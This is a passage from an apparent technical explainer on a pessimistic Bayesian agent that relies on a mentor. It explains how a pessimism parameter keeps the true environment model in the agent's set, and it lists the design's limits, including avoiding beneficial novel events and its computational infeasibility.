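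$\beta$ may need to be very close to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the chance that the true model's posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. If the true model's prior is one in a thousand, setting $\beta$ to 0.99999 is therefore enough to keep it in the set with 99% probability. For a variant with a prior of one in a million, $\beta$ would be 0.99999999. Variants for events that take longer to describe tend to have lower priors, so protecting against those events requires more pessimism and probably longer dependence on the mentor.

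The guarantee also covers all unprecedented events alike, so the agent would avoid a new cure as readily as a new kind of accident. It does not protect against harm that the mentor causes, and the agent may repeat that harm once the mentor has set a precedent. The agent is an idealised design that would have to plan over every model in its list, which is infeasible if the list is large. A practical version would need a much smaller list, which might not include the true environment.
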